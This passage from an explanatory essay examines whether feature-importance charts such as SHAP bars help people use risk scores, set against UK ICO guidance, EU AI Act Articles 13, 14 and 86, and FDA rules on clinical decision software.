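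The nurses were also affected by the decisions rather than making them, so their viewing habits are weak evidence of how a doctor would use the bars beside a risk score. The managers, whose position was closer to the doctor's, used the explanations mainly to answer complaints. One said, "When someone questions an assignment, I can show them the SHAP explanation." This may well have reduced conflict, but a manager can value a chart for ending an argument even if the nurse was right to complain.

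### What the rules expect

British guidance on explanations pays particular attention to the decision-maker, whom it calls an implementer. *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), by the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute, advises organisations to train implementers to use a model's results "responsibly and fairly". The training should cover the basics and limitations of machine learning, and the dangers of trusting automated results too much or too little. The guidance is not a statutory code, and the ICO placed it under review after Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

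A feature-importance display can't replace this training and makes more of it necessary, because people often draw conclusions that the bars don't support.

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of systems classed as high-risk to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, describe any features of the system that help to explain its output and, where appropriate, describe its input data. Attribution scores could contribute to this information, but the article does not require them. A list of inputs and a clear statement of how often each output score is right would meet more of the article's requirements than a chart of two unlabelled bars.

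Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and be free to "disregard, override or reverse the output". Feature-importance bars are meant to help with the first, but the experiments give little reason to expect them to prevent over-reliance. Freedom to override depends mostly on management. Allegheny's supervisors could override the system, but some hesitated because they thought someone was counting their overrides.

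Article 86 lets people affected by certain decisions ask for a clear explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision. A SHAP chart provides neither, because it covers only the prediction, and the decision may also have depended on a phone call, a supervisor's doubts or a shortage of staff. If European law applied in Allegheny and covered this kind of screening, a family would need to know whether the supervisor had followed the score and what else she had considered. The right covers a list of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, but not systems that count as high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product.

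Developers have more time to comply with Articles 13 and 14 because the EU postponed the high-risk duties in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it also depends on whether a system is high-risk.

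In the United States, explanations help determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate medical software as a device. Some programs that advise clinicians are exempt if they meet several conditions. One is that the clinician can "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software. A program that fails this test is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device.

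The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. To meet them, developers should explain in plain language which inputs the software needs, how it works, what data it was developed on and how well it performed in clinical validation. The clinician should also see relevant information about the patient, including missing or unexpected values.

Attribution scores supply only a small part of this. A long lactate bar shows the doctor that lactate raised the score, but she cannot judge from it whether the model gives lactate the right weight or has been tested on patients like hers. The patient's results, with a warning that the coma scale score was missing, would give her more to review, but she would also need time to review them. For this reason, the FDA regards the exemption as poorly suited to urgent decisions, and a doctor who has just received a deterioration alert may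 have only a few minutes.
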